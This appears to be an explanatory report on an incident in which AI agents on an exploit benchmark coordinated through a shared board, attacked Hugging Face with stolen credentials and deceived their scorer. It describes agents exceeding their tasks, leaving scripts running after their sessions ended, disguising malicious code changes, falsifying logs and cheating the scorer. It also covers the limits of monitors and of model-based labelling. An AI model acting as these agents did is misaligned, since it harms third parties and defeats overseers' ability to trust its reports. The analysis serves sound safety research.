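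Other agents left scripts running that would send information about the scorer to the board after their runs had ended. Like a player in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, these agents could expect nothing in return. They often acknowledged this in their reasoning, and the investigators found few explicit trades anywhere on the board. But the tag for helping peers combines generosity, loyalty to the collective and reciprocity, so the 21 agents given that tag may have helped for different reasons.

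### Agents that refused

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part. In their paraphrase of its reasoning, it concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away. OpenAI quotes an agent that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI mentions several agents that walked away, but neither account gives a total.

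Many agents that joined also recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the board for consent. A third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the proposer dropped it.

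A monitor that looked only for ethical concerns in the text would therefore have flagged agents that refused, agents that held back in one respect, and agents that carried on as before. The investigators also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing, but none did. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

### How much weight can the tags bear?

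The investigators did not have time to check the table of motives closely. A few errors would hardly affect the first row but could change the last one a great deal. If the model had wrongly tagged five of the 21 agents listed as wanting to help their peers, the true figure would be 16, almost a quarter lower.

A bigger worry is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used to interpret the other agents' reasoning, had itself taken part in the attack. Some of those agents were running on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. It also overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, and another copy of the model invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators never caught it lying,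 but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

These errors suggest that the account may be too favorable to the agents, but they don't show which rows of the table are wrong. People could label a random sample of the 100 transcripts without seeing the model's tags, and a model from another developer could label all 100. If the labels agreed, the counts would be more believable.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the log, making it show a command or result that differed from what really happened. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this, but they may have missed subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI and the investigators may be referring to different logs.

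Agents had tampered with records of their actions, which are usually easier to trust than their reasons. A decision record is safe from such tampering only if the software that writes it runs where the agents can't reach it. A search for agents planning to manipulate their written reasoning found none, and agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it. If so, agents could become less open once they expect a scorer to read their reasoning.

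Outsiders have even less evidence, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning. The investigators paraphrased the others, sometimes marking words whose meaning they were unsure of, so readers can't see how the agents worded many of their reasons.

### Causes that the agents did not mention

An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took on one another's assignments. Wijk and colleagues did not pursue this because the agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

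OpenAI reports that it trains its leading models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised ways to communicate, and training then reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the behaviour began when agents applied what they had learned with the tool to other situations. This is plausible, but many things change over a training run, so a stronger test would compare the model with one that had the same training except for the collaboration tasks.

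Agents did often mention another cause, that their tasks were impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that an OpenAI model had solved. Time may explain part of this difference, since agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board, and agents with unsolvable tasks had more reason to keep working.

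Missing safeguards also played a part, because the agents ran without the system prompt (standing instructions) and other software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, adding these could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. An agent's written reasons for joining an attack would be unlikely to reveal this cause, because the agent never saw the missing instructions.

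Other researchers have tried to reproduce parts of the incident. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that agents contacted others much more often when their prompt included a line saying they had been "trained to collaborate effectively with other agents". The paper suggests this may be crude evidence for the effect of training. But the agents could also have read the line as permission to contact others, and reading about training is different from having gone through it. One agent in these experiments wrote in its submission that it had got the answer from Hugging Face, but called this cheating only when the researchers asked.

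*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that, when no rule prohibited messages, a single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent shared a key. The experiment reproduced the start of the coordination, but not the credential sharing that made the attack on Hugging Face possible.
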